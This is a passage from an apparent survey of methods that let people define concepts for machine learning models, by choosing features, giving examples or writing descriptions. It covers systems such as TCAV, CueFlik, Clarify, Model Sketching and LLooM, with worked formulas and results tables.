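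Lage and Doshi-Velez built an artificial dataset to show why they need both scores. Each concept consisted of two unrelated groups of features, much as diabetes includes type I and type II, and two of the concepts had similar effects on the label. A program that used only the probability of acceptance could not find a concept's second group, because nothing in it resembled the seed. A program that used only accuracy wasted proposals on features of the wrong concept. Concept accuracy was 0.892 with the probability of acceptance alone, 0.978 with accuracy alone and 0.994 with both.

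### Results with a simulated user

The main experiments used two real datasets. One contains the words in Yelp reviews of 7,496 restaurants, and the model predicts whether a restaurant has a good or bad rating. The concepts for this dataset were mention of service, positive ambiance and positive food texture. The other contains the records of 9,802 patients with depression, and the model predicts each patient's antipsychotic prescription. The concepts here were anxiety, addiction, hospital or emergency visits, and being female. Lage and Doshi-Velez removed the recorded gender from the data, so the model had to infer it from other codes, such as those for childbirth.

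Lage and Doshi-Velez compared their method with two other interactive methods, which also got ten answers per concept. One was active learning, in which the simulated user said whether a concept applied to a whole record or restaurant. The other was a topic model with anchor words, based on work by Lund and colleagues (2018). An anchor word can occur in only one topic. Making "crispy" an anchor pulls its topic towards the words that reviewers use along with it. Researchers consider this easier to guide than the older kind of interactive topic model, in which users state which words belong together. But the algorithm still chooses the rest of the topic's words, and the user can't easily remove a single one. In the restaurant data, for example, the topic for food texture included "vegas". A topic model also has to account for every word in the collection, so Lage and Doshi-Velez had to add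 five irrelevant topics for each concept to cover the remaining words.

The table gives averages over 25 sets of seed features. The last three methods use no concepts.

| Method | Yelp: concept accuracy | Yelp: task accuracy | Hospital: concept accuracy | Hospital: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and Doshi-Velez | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.606 |
| Active learning | 0.612 | 0.753 | 0.598 | 0.581 |
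| Anchor-word topic model | 0.596 | 0.811 | 0.648 | 0.611 |
| Sparse logistic regression | – | 0.696 | – | 0.588 |
| Neural network | – | 0.909 | – | 0.635 |
| Random forest | – | 0.935 | – | 0.670 |

The feature-based method has the highest concept accuracy on both datasets by a clear margin. Its task accuracy is about the same as the topic model's on the hospital data and three points lower on Yelp. The random forest, a black-box model that combines 200 decision trees, has higher task accuracy than the feature-based method, by more than 15 points on Yelp and six on the hospital data. Both datasets have equal numbers of positive and negative labels, so guessing would score 0.5, and no method predicts the prescription well.

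The comparison with sparse logistic regression is less impressive than it looks, because that model could use only about as many features as the other models had concepts, which on Yelp means about three words. The workshop version included a second logistic regression with about as many inputs as the method had proposals. It scored 0.641 on the hospital data, against 0.604 for the concept-based model. Grouping the codes into concepts made the model easier to read, but there is little evidence that it improved the predictions.

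The workshop version also measured the effect of the user's refusals. When the program added every feature it proposed without asking the user, task accuracy rose from 0.756 to 0.854 on Yelp and from 0.604 to 0.648 on the hospital data, but concept accuracy fell from 0.806 to 0.759 on Yelp and from 0.811 to 0.634 on the hospital data. Without refusals, the hospital concepts included many codes that predicted the prescription but had little to do with the concepts' names. How the program chose its questions mattered much less. A variant that used only the probability of acceptance had almost the same concept accuracy as the full method, although the full method did better in the later paper.

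### How the reference lists help the method

Neither dataset had concept labels, so the lists that Lage, the paper's first author, made for the simulated user also determined which records counted as having the concept.

This gives the method a large advantage. Every feature it adds comes from the reference list, so any record it labels anxious is also labeled anxious by the reference. It can only make mistakes by leaving something out. The other two methods can also err by including too much, and they had to approximate a list of features with a different kind of model. Some of the lead in concept accuracy must come from this match between the method and the reference. If the reference labels had come from clinicians who read the charts, the lists could have been wrong and the lead might have been smaller.

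Missing features are also a serious weakness. In the Yelp run with the highest concept accuracy, the finished list for "mention of service" contained only the word "reservation". The reference list also had "waiter", "hostess", "manager" and about 20 others. A restaurant whose reviews complain about the waiters but never mention a reservation would therefore be classified as having no mention of service. "Reservation" is a reasonable word to include, so a person can be right to accept every proposed feature and still end up with a concept far from what they meant.

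The program stops proposing features when none of those remaining would improve the predictions, even if the list is obviously incomplete. Lage and Doshi-Velez suspect that some words on the Yelp lists belong to their concepts but hurt the predictions, and they count it as an advantage that the method avoids them. Avoiding these words helps task accuracy, but if someone wants "mention of service" to mean just that, it can narrow her concept without her knowing.

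The seeds were also favourable, because Lage chose features that represented each concept well and excluded several that often affected the predictions too little for the method to use. The paper says users should check their seeds the same way before they begin. A clinician whose concept has no bearing on the label would get little from the method, however well she understood the concept.

The paper also tests whether a user could do as well as the method by writing the feature lists herself. It simulates this with features drawn at random from the reference lists. On Yelp, the resulting model never reached the method's task accuracy, and on the hospital data it needed up to about 50 features per concept. Only one hospital concept, being female, has a list that long; the others have between 11 and 19 codes. In the workshop version, which had more hospital concepts and let the threshold vary,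 four or five random features per concept came close to the method's accuracy. The later paper doesn't explain this difference, which matters in practice because most clinicians could probably think of five codes without a program, and they wouldn't pick them at random.

### A psychiatrist's answers

In a small test reported in the workshop version, Lage interviewed a practising psychiatrist over Zoom and had them use the program to define insomnia, anxiety and overweight, with ten proposals for each. The psychiatrist found most of the decisions "almost instantaneous because it fits a mental model". Some proposals were irrelevant, such as a skin condition for insomnia, but the psychiatrist expected the program to explore and didn't mind. Others were sensible, such as lorazepam after the psychiatrist had accepted clonazepam.

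The hard cases were codes that often accompany a condition without being part of it, such as group psychotherapy for anxiety or type II diabetes for overweight. In the finished model, the list for "overweight" had grown from obesity to include raised blood fats, a glucose test, two codes for type II diabetes and the diabetes drug glyburide. A thin patient with diabetes and a glucose test in her record would count as overweight. The model gave this concept a negative weight, which a reader would take as a finding about body weight, although much of the evidence concerns diabetes.

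The psychiatrist accepted all five of these additions, but the same paper's simulated user would have refused them because none is on its reference list for "overweight". For anxiety and insomnia, everything the psychiatrist accepted was also on the reference lists. One interview can't show how often people make such decisions, but it does show that the simulation left out a problem that appeared with the first real user.

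### How well people judge features

The best evidence from human participants on choosing features is older and concerns news stories and newsgroup posts. In their 2006 study, Raghavan and colleagues found that people took 2.8 seconds on average to judge a feature and 14.3 seconds to judge a document. People could therefore answer about 50 questions about features in the time it took to label ten documents. Lage and Doshi-Velez compared methods using the same number of answers for each, so a comparison by time would probably have favoured their method even more.

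People were also reasonably accurate. Raghavan and colleagues compared people's choices with the 20 most informative features, calculated from all the labelled documents. On average, 58% of the features people marked were among the 20, and people found 65% of the 20. A classifier that had seen 50 labelled documents found only 38%. One participant without a background in finance kept confusing stories about company earnings with stories about acquisitions, yet missed only six of the 20 features for earnings. Another rejected "ct" because she didn't realise it stood for cents until she read the documents later. This is a good reason to show features in context.

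Although judging features was quick, participants found it harder than judging documents, rating its ease at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.2 for documents. Those who knew little about a topic found judging features very hard.

Raghavan and colleagues then stored the answers and replayed them to a learning program. They measured its performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of relevant stories the program found with the share of its choices that were right. For stories about Hurricane Mitch, the score after seven labelled documents was 0.04 without the feature judgments and 0.60 with them. The gain was smaller across ten news topics for which words from official topic descriptions stood in for people's answers. The average score there after 22 documents was 0.18 without those words and 0.22 with them.

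Replaying real answers keeps people's mistakes in the experiment and still allows many repetitions. This method would have suited the hospital data. A clinician who spent 2.8 seconds on each code could judge all 989 for one concept in about 46 minutes, though unfamiliar codes would take longer to judge than ordinary words.

These results only partly apply to Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, because the participants answered a different question. Raghavan and colleagues asked them whether a word would help tell one topic from another. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, a clinician has to say whether a code is part of the meaning of "anxiety", and the psychiatrist's trouble with diabetes suggests that this is harder to judge.

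### Features from crowds, rules and questions

Individual pixels aren't meaningful features that a person could choose from, so Flock (Cheng and Bernstein, 2015) uses paid online workers to supply features for images. Some workers suggest properties that might distinguish the images, and others label the images with them. The system then refines the set of properties where it often misclassifies images. AdaFlock (Takahama and colleagues, 2018) works similarly. Lage and Doshi-Velez point out that both systems use people to improve the predictions. The properties make sense to the workers who suggested them, but the eventual user doesn't help decide what they mean.

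For text, *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024) replaces single features with rules, which a program extracts automatically and an expert accepts or rejects. The expert also labels individual cases. The method limits the expert's total time and counts a separate amount of time for each kind of answer, which accounts for the difference Raghavan and colleagues measured. The paper also reports that rules made from short word sequences, which most earlier systems used, have limited effectiveness and differ from the rules experts provide.

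Some concepts have no convenient features to choose from. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) deals with reward models, which predict which of two responses from an AI system people will prefer. Its concepts are qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, which no list of words could define. The system therefore learns them from people's labels on individual responses. Labelling every concept for every pair would cost too much, so the system requests the labels it estimates will be most informative. Selecting labels this way made concept learning more efficient without reducing the accuracy of the predicted preferences. People can label a particular response as helpful, but they can't inspect or edit a definition of helpfulness.

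*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) comes closer to the original aim. Its system, HACHI, defines each concept by a yes-or-no question about a patient's clinical notes. An AI agent finds phrases in the notes that are associated with the outcome, uses them to suggest new questions, and answers each question for every patient by reading the notes. It goes through the model's concepts in turn and replaces one whenever a new question predicts better on held-out patients. Between rounds, a team that includes clinicians reviews the results and adjusts the procedure. The team no longer has to judge codes one at a time, and a question can cover things that a record has no code for. But within a round, the system chooses questions only by how well they predict, so a question that predicts well but means little to a clinician stays until someone on the team notices it. A clinician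 also can't check a question as she could check a list, because she can't tell from its wording how the agent will answer it for a particular patient.

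## Can a person define a concept by showing examples?

CueFlik, an image search program that Fogarty and colleagues built in 2008, learns concepts from examples. This suits a concept like "quiet scenery", which a person can recognize at a glance but can't define by choosing features from a list, because no single measurement of an image corresponds to "quiet". The user might search for "mountain", drag a few scenic pictures into a panel as positive examples and add some unsuitable ones as negative examples. The program then re-ranks the results. The user can save the concept and apply it to a later search, such as "water".

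To rank an image, CueFlik finds the positive example and the negative example most similar to it:

score = 1 − d_P / (d_P + d_N)

Here d_P is the distance from the image to the nearest positive example, and d_N is the distance to the nearest negative one. If d_P is 2 and d_N is 6 (invented numbers), the image scores 0.75. An image equally far from both scores 0.5.

Which images count as similar depends on the concept, so CueFlik has to learn this too. It measures distance in several ways, including colour, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture, and adds the results into a weighted total D. It chooses the weights that minimise

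Σ D(positive pairs) + Σ D(negative pairs) + ln Σ e^(−D(all pairs))

The first two terms are small when examples with the same label are close together. The third is small when the examples as a whole are spread out, which stops the program from setting every weight to zero. If the positive examples are all mostly yellow and have nothing else in common, and the negative examples aren't yellow, colour gets most of the weight. The user doesn't have to deal with the weights and sees only the ranking they produce.

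### Which examples to show the user

Users choose their examples from what is on the screen, so the display can affect the concept. Fogarty and colleagues tested this with twelve people and six versions of the interface. In each trial, participants got a sheet of ten target images, such as product photos from a search for "stereo". They had two and a half minutes to train a concept that would rank those images highly among about 1,000 results. The program didn't show the targets in the results, so participants couldn't use them as examples.

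Three versions showed the whole ranking, and three showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. Participants who saw only the best and worst matches trained significantly better concepts, with fewer examples and in less time. Fogarty and colleagues suspect that a full ranking draws people's attention to borderline images in the middle. When people try to correct these, the program may start giving weight to irrelevant features of odd images.

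The best matches have the drawback of closely resembling the examples the user has already given. Amershi and colleagues therefore designed overviews, which show a varied sample of the images the program currently accepts and another of those it rejects. In one kind of overview, the program picks images one at a time, each as different as possible from those already picked and as typical as possible of those that remain. Another kind illustrates the main ways the images vary. Twenty people trained two concepts with each of five interfaces, four of them overviews, and every interface displayed 84 images.

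| | Best and worst matches | Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of targets at the best point (lower is better) | 149 | 128 |
| Average rank of targets at the end | 223 | 178 |
| Seconds to reach the best point | 120 | 108 |
| Seconds of training after that | 56 | 89 |

The overviews led to significantly better concepts, both at the best point and at the end. But people using either kind of interface had no good way of knowing when to stop, and they carried on long after their concept had stopped improving. With the overviews, they spent almost half their time working past the best point, and the targets slipped 50 places. One participant noticed that "as I kept going it did worse". Some of this decline is to be expected, because the researchers picked the best point afterwards and a fluctuating score will usually be lower at any other time.

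Two of the overviews also displayed each chosen image next to similar ones. Amershi and colleagues hoped this would help users see what the images had in common, since CueFlik works with properties such as edge measurements rather than terms people use, like "fuzzy". But the similar images made the concepts worse, with an average final rank of 197 compared with 159 without them, probably because they took up space that more varied images could have filled.

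Concepts also carried over to new searches fairly well. In Fogarty and colleagues' study, people used an average of 17.4 examples per search when they kept a concept across three related searches, and 24.2 when they started afresh each time. The quality did not differ significantly. All of these scores measure how well people reproduced a concept chosen by the researchers. When participants invented their own concepts, such as "sports action shots", the researchers had no targets to score them against.

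### A concept as a direction inside a network

Programmers designed CueFlik's measurements by hand, but a neural network learns its own during training. At each layer, it converts an image into a list of numbers called activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used these activations in a method called TCAV. Without changing the trained network, TCAV tests whether it relies on a concept that a user defines by choosing examples, such as whether "striped" affects its recognition of zebras.

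1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. With two activations, the boundary is a line. With thousands, it is the equivalent flat surface in more dimensions.
4. It takes the vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures and scaled to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, v.
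5. For a picture of a zebra, it calculates how the network's score for "zebra" changes as the activations move a tiny distance along v.

The last quantity is a directional derivative:

S = ∇h · v

Here h is the zebra score and ∇h is its gradient, which gives the rate at which h changes with each activation. For example, if a layer has two activations, v = (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1), then S = 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4. Because S is positive, making the activations slightly more "striped" raises the zebra score. A step of 0.01 along v raises it by about 0.004.

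To describe the network's behaviour for all zebras, the program repeats step 5 for every zebra picture and reports the fraction with S above zero:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S > 0) / (number of class images)

If five pictures gave 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the score would be 0.8 because four of the five values are positive. It would still be 0.8 if those four values were all 0.001. A high score therefore means that the concept shifts the prediction in the same direction for most pictures, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift.

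The classifier in step 3 finds some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even if the "concept" is a random collection. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues trained the vector many times, typically 500, with a new set of random pictures each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5. In one layer of a network, this test ruled out "dotted" for zebras despite its high score.

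A concept can pass the test with a score only slightly above 0.5. Suppose the 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 (again invented numbers). The t value is 0.02 / (0.1/√500), or about 4.5, which easily passes, even though a score of 0.52 means that the concept helps in barely more than half of the pictures. The test can show that a result is stable, but the user still has to look at the score to judge whether it matters.

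Kim and colleagues checked the scores against a known answer by training four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The captions were always right for one network and often wrong for others. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed which had relied on the captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Every network relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs. For cucumbers, the picture mattered more as the captions became less reliable.

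Fifty online workers tried to answer the same question from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. They identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is strong evidence against relying on saliency maps for this purpose. However, the workers saw no TCAV scores, so the experiment didn't test how well people would understand those.

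In a medical test, a network graded eye damage from diabetes on a scale from 0 to 4. TCAV showed that its grade 1 predictions were sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often graded mild cases too severely, which fits this finding. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less importance at grade 1. TCAV can only measure such a fault, so she would have needed another method to correct it.

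### Training a detector from image patches

TCAV requires the user to have a concept in mind and some pictures of it. A developer who wants to know why a network makes mistakes may have neither. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, a system for such cases. It cuts images into patches, runs them through the network, and lays them out on a map with similar patches close together. Colours on the map can show where the network went wrong.

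A developer who notices orange and black stripes among the network's errors can mark four or five patches as positive examples and the same number as negative ones. ConceptExtract then trains a small concept detector on the network's activations, which took about 50 seconds on the researchers' machine. The detector gives every patch a confidence between 0 and 1. The developer looks for patches where the detector is confident but wrong, labels some of them and retrains it. Uncertainty sampling, the usual rule in active learning, would instead select the patches the detector is least sure about.

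Zhao and colleagues tested the detectors on road scenes containing lost cargo and other obstacles, and checked the results against existing labels such as "dogs" and "bobby cars" (ride-on toy cars). Users supplied ten positive and ten negative patches, then four more of each in three further rounds. For "standard objects", about 80% of the detector's 100 most confident choices were correct, although it had learned from only about 3% of the data. For the two concepts they compared, every version with user-chosen patches beat standard active learning, even one that received two positive and two negative patches per round.

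This advantage can't be credited entirely to people's choice of examples. Users could also crop a patch to the part that showed the concept, while the standard method had to use whole patches. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the interface help most.

The detector's accuracy also depends on the network whose activations it uses. The road network had learned only to distinguish road, cargo and background, and its activations did not separate toy cars from other cargo very well. About 40% of the detector's top 50 choices for "bobby cars" were right. With activations from VGG-16, a network trained to classify many kinds of objects, this rose to about 70%, and for "dogs" it rose from about 50% to 90%. A person can therefore give good examples and still get a poor detector if the network's activations don't distinguish the concept from other things.

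The researchers also used a concept to improve the road network. It sometimes missed obstacles in the shade of trees, so they trained a detector for "shadow" and found that the network did worse on images with shadows. They added artificial shadows to its training images, and its score for lost cargo, which measures how much the predicted area overlaps the true one, rose from 50.6% to 53.1%. A second network improved from 57.4% to 58.6%. The gains are modest, and the researchers didn't compare this method with other ways of altering the images, but the results suggest that the concept identified a real weakness. The only outside feedback came from an industry expert who watched a demonstration by video call and thought the system would be useful for collecting difficult cases.

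### Naming the regions a network relies on

Users can also start from the regions that a network relies on and decide what to call them. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) did this with a network that identifies birds, in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. Its 4,096 activations were too many to inspect, so for each species they trained a small network to reproduce the original's scores from five features. For each photograph, they kept the features that together supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species and highlighted the region behind each one.

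Five people then sorted the highlighted regions into groups and named them, for instance "beak" or "open wing". They could merge groups, move regions between them and leave out anything that made no sense. The study covered twelve species, with 1,502 regions in 691 photographs. Unlike the users of Pan and Zhang's image classifier, these annotators could divide the regions from one feature among several concepts. They often needed to, since the share of a feature's regions that belonged to its most common concept averaged between 37% and 77%, depending on the species.

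For most species, annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the regions unnamed. Some of these regions were in the background or at the edge of the picture, and others had too few similar regions to form a group. Most explanations had at least one named region, but for most annotators, fewer than half had every region named.

The annotators largely agreed on which regions to name. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared the annotators' groups by pairing each group from one annotator with the best-matching group from another. On average, 78% of the regions both had named fell into matching groups, or 91% if one person's group could match several of the other's. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because they aren't corrected for chance. If two people each divided the regions into two groups at random, the best pairing would still cover at least half of them.

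Annotators agreed less on the names than on the groups. One annotator's "eye" corresponded to "head", "eye" and "head and wing" in another's list. This makes the explanations harder to interpret. For one annotator, 88% of the predictions for the black-capped vireo had "eye" as their only explanation, which might lead a developer to distrust the network for ignoring the rest of the bird. If the annotator had called the same regions "head", the developer might not have worried. A later study, *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021), again found significant agreement between participants' concepts on two image recognition tasks.

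### Learning from pairs

A single example doesn't show which of its properties matters. Two examples can help if the teacher adds which property they share, such as colour. Stammer, Memmel and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Disentanglement*, trained a network on such pairs. Each image shows one geometric object, and the objects vary in shape, size and colour. The two objects in each of the 5,000 training pairs share one or two of these properties, and the network receives information about which ones.

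The network has a separate set of slots for each property. For colour, one slot might come to represent blue and another red. Stammer and colleagues call the slots' contents prototypes, but these are learned lists of numbers and not real images like the prototypes in iBCM. The network compares an image with each slot and converts the similarities s_k into shares that add up to 1:

Π_k = e^(s_k/τ) / Σ e^(s_m/τ)

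The constant τ controls how decisive the choice is. With invented similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the shares are 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26 when τ = 1, and 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 when τ = 0.1. Training gradually lowers τ until each image in effect has one slot for colour, one for shape and one for size.

The network then redraws the image from these slots alone, and its only training signal is the difference between the drawing and the original. If a pair of images shares a colour, the program swaps the contents of their colour slots before the network redraws them. Suppose one image is a light blue circle and the other a dark blue square. If the colour slots also contained information about shape, the swap would spoil both drawings. The easiest way for the network to draw well after a swap is to put only the shared property in the colour slots, so both shades end up in the same slot for blue.

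A user can inspect the result by having the network draw what each slot represents. If a slot looks wrong, she can tell the network never to use it, or specify that particular images should have a certain concept. She can also assign a new colour to an unused slot. To add a property nobody considered at first, such as texture, she needs a new set of slots and new pairs. Stammer and colleagues simulated these corrections instead of asking people to make them.

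Pairs remove some of the ambiguity that single examples leave, but the teacher has to supply more information. Someone must know beforehand that colour, shape and size are the properties that matter, and the method assumes that each object has exactly one value for each. The pairs must also vary enough to separate these properties. If every pair with the same colour also had the same shape, the network could store both in the colour slots and still reproduce every drawing correctly. These conditions are easy to meet with drawings of circles and squares but much harder to meet with photographs of mountains.

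### When several concepts fit the same examples

Examples work best for properties that people recognise but struggle to describe, such as the look of water. Examples also take little preparation. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 search-engine pictures per concept to find that a network associated dumbbells with the arms holding them.

A set of examples nearly always fits more than one concept. Suppose a user wants pictures of yellow cars, and all her positive examples happen to be outdoors. The examples share three properties (yellow, car and outdoors), and the concept could be any one of these or any combination, which makes seven possibilities. More pictures of yellow cars outdoors won't eliminate any of the seven.

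A well-chosen example can eliminate several possible concepts at once. If the person teaching the model rejects a yellow flower in a garden, the concept can't be "yellow", "outdoors" or "yellow and outdoors". That leaves "car", "yellow car", "car outdoors" and "yellow car outdoors". Rejecting a red car in the street leaves only "yellow car" and "yellow car outdoors". Accepting a yellow car in a showroom then shows that the concept is "yellow car".

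The useful negative examples are near misses, which have every property of the concept but one. Random pictures are rarely near misses, yet TCAV uses them as its standard negative examples, and CueFlik uses them until the user supplies her own. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the three most similar were pinstripes. Most random pictures contain neither executives nor suits, so the training examples gave the classifier no reason to separate executives from suits. TCAV can also use related concepts as negative examples, such as dotted and meshed textures for "striped", so that the classifier has to find what is particular to stripes.

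Even a user who chooses her examples carefully can only rule out the wrong interpretations she thinks of. CueFlik's participants successfully trained concepts such as "sports action shots", although the program has no measure of action. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that it relied on features that happened to go with action in those search results, such as close-ups of people or a large area of a single colour from a player's jersey. An action shot taken from a distance could have shown the user that the program wasn't ranking by action. Participants did notice a problem when they tried to refine a good visual concept with examples that had a similar meaning but looked different. They expected the program to keep ranking by appearance and also take meaning into account, but the ranking changed in ways they couldn't predict.

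The first user could have given the words "yellow car" instead of carefully choosing examples, but finding words that could replace examples of "quiet scenery" is much harder.

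## Can a person define a concept in words?

A user who wants pictures of yellow cars can type "yellow car" and get a concept detector without labelling any images. The program passes her description to a model already trained on a huge collection of pictures and text, which then scores each new input. She no longer has to think of near misses, but the detector depends on what the model associates with "yellow car", which may differ from what she meant.

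### From a phrase to a score, a threshold and a revision

For images, the scoring model is often CLIP, which converts both pictures and text into lists of numbers. Its training used pictures with their captions, and it adjusted the lists until each picture's list was close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The match between an image I and a text T is the cosine similarity of their lists, e_I and e_T:

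sim(I, T) = e_I · e_T / (‖e_I‖ ‖e_T‖)

If the lists were (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. Real lists have hundreds of numbers.

For text, the program can use a language model to check whether the description applies. For example, it might send the model a numbered list of comments with an instruction to label each one "motivational" or "not motivational".

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a user can revise a description. A classifier meant to tell squares from ovals has learned to use colour instead. The scores in this version are invented.

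1. The user sees the squares that the classifier got right next to those it got wrong. The first group is blue and the second is red, so she types "red".
2. CLIP scores every square against "red". Four red squares score 0.29, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.23, and all the blue ones score below 0.22.
3. The program applies a threshold of 0.25. It counts three of the squares as red and misses the fourth.
4. The screen shows which squares fall on each side of the threshold, along with a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the description separates the classifier's errors from its correct answers.
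5. She notices the red square on the wrong side and tries "crimson" or "red square" instead.

The display helps her distinguish two problems. If red squares are on the wrong side, CLIP is scoring her words badly and she should rephrase them. If all the squares are on the correct side but the rating is low, colour doesn't explain the errors and she needs a different idea.

The threshold also discards information that doesn't belong to the concept. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person would answer "no" if asked whether a blue-breasted bird has a gray breast, whereas a similarity score might be 0.2. A prediction function that receives the 0.2 can use it as a hint about the species, which researchers call leakage.

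### Describing what a classifier gets wrong

Users of Clarify describe a property that the classifier should ignore. Lee and colleagues chose this task because people are often better at spotting errors than at stating a complete rule.

Once the user has settled on a description, the program divides the training images of that class into those that match it (D₁) and those that don't (D₂). It then retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimise the larger of the two average losses, where a loss measures how wrong the predictions are:

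max(L(D₁), L(D₂))

Suppose one version of a classifier has an average loss of 0.1 on 900 blue squares and 2.0 on 100 red ones (invented numbers), for an overall average of 0.29. Another version has average losses of 0.3 and 0.4, for an overall average of 0.31. Ordinary training selects the first version because its overall average is lower, while Clarify selects the second because its larger group loss is 0.4 rather than 2.0.

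Lee and colleagues tested the system with 26 non-experts on two datasets. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water, and classifiers tend to rely on the background. CelebA contains faces, and classifiers trained to detect blond hair tend to rely on gender. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The main measure was accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as land birds on water.

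| Training method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary, with balanced classes | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| With participants' descriptions | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| With group labels for individual images (Group DRO) | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

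On CelebA, a few minutes of work gave an impressive result, within six points of a method that needs far more labelling. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was about six points higher than with ordinary training, but average accuracy was twelve points lower, and for many uses that loss would outweigh the gain.

The participants' results are also somewhat inflated because they use only each person's best description, chosen by its worst-group accuracy after retraining. Someone using Clarify in practice would not have the group labels needed to choose it. Some of the best descriptions for CelebA were "smiles" and "glasses", which have little to do with the known problem, so part of the gain may come from splitting the images and retraining, whatever the description. Retraining with random phrases would show how much.

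Some participants found that the CelebA classifiers regularly misclassified people with "dirty blonde" or "bleach blond" hair, a problem Lee and colleagues had not known about. Others wrote descriptions that were too general to help, or noticed only large, obvious objects.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and described 31 weaknesses, such as a classifier recognising sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The classifier still got most of the difficult images wrong. Because the users were the system's own designers, the test is little evidence of what non-experts could achieve on ImageNet.

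They also tried an automatic method for finding such weaknesses. For the class "bighorn", a wild sheep, it suggested "goat", which is close to the class name and doesn't explain why the classifier fails. Retraining with the automatic suggestions reduced accuracy on the images those suggestions picked out from 45.2% to 44.3%.

### Building a rough model from described concepts

Descriptions can also supply the concepts for a new model. *Model Sketching* (Lam, Freitas and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool in which a user types a word or short phrase and within seconds sees every example in her data ranked by that concept. GPT-3 scores text and CLIP scores images. The user picks the concepts she wants and can join them with "and" or "or". The tool then fits a simple function, such as a linear regression, to predict her labels from the concept scores.

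Seventeen people with machine learning experience used the tool to decide which internet memes a social media site should remove. Each had labelled 40 memes beforehand, 20 for building the model and 20 for testing it. In about 30 minutes, they created an average of 12.2 concepts and 4.1 models. All of them tried concepts they had not listed at the start. One participant began with profanity, moved on to racism, and then tried Islamophobia after noticing that much of the hostility was aimed at Muslims.

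The detectors were less reliable than their accuracy suggests. Four of the researchers labelled the memes for several popular concepts, such as "religion" and "violence", and compared their labels with the detectors' output. Accuracy was 0.78 for text concepts and 0.90 for image concepts. But the text concepts were present in 19.4% of cases on average and the image concepts in 13.3%, so detectors that always answered "no" would have scored about 0.81 for text and 0.87 for images. When the text detectors reported that a concept was present, they were right 55% of the time, and they found 66% of the cases where a concept was present.

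The finished models did well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones. A model the researchers built with the tool predicted whether a film review was positive with 91% accuracy, compared with 93% for the best published model. On the original version of the meme task, their model scored 0.584, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.845 for the best published model.

GPT-3 and the 2021 version of CLIP are now old, and newer models would probably score many of these concepts better. The findings about how people revised their concepts may stay relevant longer. On average, participants had 8.5 ideas for concepts and left 4.2 of them out of their best model. They rarely reworded a concept. If the first term gave poor results, they often assumed the model could not understand the idea and dropped it, when a synonym might have worked. Others used only concrete words they thought the model would know.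 Even with a tool that makes concepts easy to describe, people can end up choosing the concepts the model handles well over the ones they care about.

Fourteen of the 17 participants were satisfied with their models, but Lam and colleagues warn against using such models as explanations, which would require much more accurate concepts. In one of their own demonstrations, for example, a restaurant reviewer ranked "presentation" and "vibes" among the things that mattered in a rating, and the fitted model gave both large negative weights. The researchers concluded that these factors influenced the ratings less than the reviewer intended. But a large negative weight means that a high score for "vibes" lowers the predicted rating, not that "vibes" has little influence. It could also mean that the reviewer and GPT-3 disagree about which reviews describe good vibes.

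### Concepts that a language model proposes

The users described so far had to think of the concepts themselves. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents LLooM, which uses a language model to propose concepts from a collection of texts. LLooM condenses the texts into short extracts, groups similar extracts and asks the language model what each group has in common. Each proposed concept comes with a written criterion, and the language model scores every text against it. The process can be repeated on the new concepts to produce broader ones. On a set of misogynistic posts, an ordinary topic model produced "women, power, female", while LLooM produced "Criticism of traditional gender roles", with the criterion "Does the example critique or challenge traditional gender roles or expectations?"

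An analyst decides what to do with the proposals, and can suggest a theme at the start, rewrite a criterion or add a concept. Researchers who had previously studied a set of political posts narrowed the concept "policy-related" to posts that blame a policy for a crisis. They also added "social distrust", defined as distrust of other people or society. LLooM found twice as many high-quality topics on average as the topic model, and its concepts covered 93% of the texts, compared with 77.7% for the topic model. Coverage is the share of texts that the language model matched to some concept, whether or not a reader would agree with the match.

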